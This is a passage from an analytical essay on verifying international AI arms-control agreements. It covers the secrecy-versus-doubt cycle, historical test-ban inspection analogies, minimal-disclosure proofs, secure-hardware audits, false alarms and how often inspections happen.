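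Researchers could test part of the hypothesis without secret information. They could train versions of a vehicle-recognition model with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, and measure each version's mistakes on familiar and unfamiliar terrain. Volunteers could review each version's suggestions, with either 20 seconds or two minutes per suggestion. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a civilian task, such as finding tumours in scans. If Fujimoto and Benz are right, compute should explain more of the variation in harmful mistakes in the military task than in the civilian one. Judging by the leaks from Israel, review time would probably matter more than compute.

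### How secrecy and doubt can feed each other

Daley's main argument is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. When one government fears espionage, it limits the data it will share, and the other becomes less sure that the first is complying. Legislators and security agencies, whose support the agreement needs, point to this uncertainty and demand stricter proof. That requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

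According to the results on power meters, a meter alone might miss 41 percent of a machine's capacity, and an American senator could fairly object to that gap. To reduce it to 5.9 percent, the verifier has to re-run Chinese training work, which Beijing could fairly object to as well.

Daley expects progress in AI to speed up the cycle. Software that can find a hidden run in power data may also be able to infer a laboratory's schedule by combining that data with the laboratory's hiring and publications. A government has to consider what its rival could learn from the records today and what it could learn from them in ten years with better software.

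His historical example is the gap between three and seven inspections a year in the test-ban talks of 1963. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret nuclear test, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of finding the test, and seven a 14 percent chance. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors. Scientists could make estimates like these, but they couldn't determine how much risk each government should accept. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five inspections might not have been enough.

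Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley adds that people can use real uncertainty strategically. A nuclear test in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed that conditions would favour a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. A compute threshold would lead to the same kind of dispute, over what size of undeclared run the system must detect and how soon.

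The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Uppsala, scored the verification rules in 31 arms control agreements on features such as inspectors' access and independence. Users of its interactive tool can change the ranking of treaties by weighting the features differently, so a measure of strictness depends partly on judgement. AI agreements already face domestic opposition. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control altogether, so more accurate meters for computing power probably wouldn't change their minds.

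Still, the cycle doesn't have to continue until the talks collapse. Daley describes how it could work but doesn't measure how strong each step is, and reciprocity counteracts it. A senator who demanded entry to Chinese military data centres would probably have to accept Chinese inspectors in American ones. The United States dropped its proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites for the same reason.

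### Disclosing only the result

Minimal-disclosure methods try to provide better proof without allowing more spying. Their designers want a system that processes secret records and releases only the answer, as the zero-knowledge method does for warheads. Ben Harack, the Oxford report's lead author, argued in Lawfare in April 2026 that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

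Reporting a daily pass or fail could disclose much less than reporting hourly power readings. An hourly reading with 1,000 distinguishable levels contains up to about 10 bits of information, so a day of readings contains up to about 240 bits. A daily pass or fail contains at most one bit, and if the site passes 99 percent of the time, it contains about 0.08 bits on average. But even one bit can be sensitive if, for example, it reveals that a military site has suddenly started working at full capacity.

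Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He accepts that this work demonstrates a method, but not that a complete system would withstand a hostile state. He wants designers to specify what each device could reveal, test it with repeated questions, and let the inspected side audit what the device collected and passed on. Even then, nothing could stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with information from other sources.

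Tests of particular tools have had mixed results. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes. They show that an operator used a particular model to produce an answer, but don't cover training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems for training that prove each update to a model and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. It presents small adjustments to an existing model as the natural starting point, and these take far less computation than a run of 10^26 operations. *OVIG* reports that current proofs require too much computation and are too hard to use for routine training of large models.

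Secure hardware is closer to practical use for testing finished models. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs a test inside a protected part of a processor and publishes a signed result. Testing this way cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor, and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. A test that costs $1,000 on graphics chips would cost about $21,700. A government could afford that for an occasional test, but not for monitoring everything a data centre does.

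A proof that a declared run followed the rules also can't rule out another run on different chips. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes addressing this at known sites by checking all the data that leaves them. If a permitted calculation can predict nearly all of that data, little room is left for the results of secret work. The paper describes three ways to do the check confidentially: the operator repeats the work inside the verifier's enclosure, the verifier repeats it inside the operator's, or the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof. The prototype is still only planned, and none of the three methods would cover a site that nobody knows about.

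False alarms could also undo much of the benefit. With 200 sites each checked once a day and one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the secretariat would have 73 false alarms a year. Each would lead to questions about what the chips were doing, and answering them might disclose a lot, even if the system discloses very little when a site passes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the *System Overview* paper, warns that a cheat could blame a malfunction, but that treating every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. It recommends testing the system for typical faults beforehand and agreeing on steps for investigating an alarm.

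The investigation would have to be fast. If inspectors checked the records every 90 days, a developer who began a 100-day training run just after a visit could finish 90 percent of it before the next one. With monthly checks, the developer could finish about 30 percent. Once training ends, the developer can copy the model, and inspectors can't be sure of finding every copy. Daley therefore wants checks during training and consequences agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

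He also recommends that experts from both countries test the equipment together before their governments negotiate. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI. The first joint tests could use a commercial data centre training a public model, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. These tests would show how often the equipment missed undeclared work or raised a false alarm, but they might not show whether it would protect all the secrets at a classified site.
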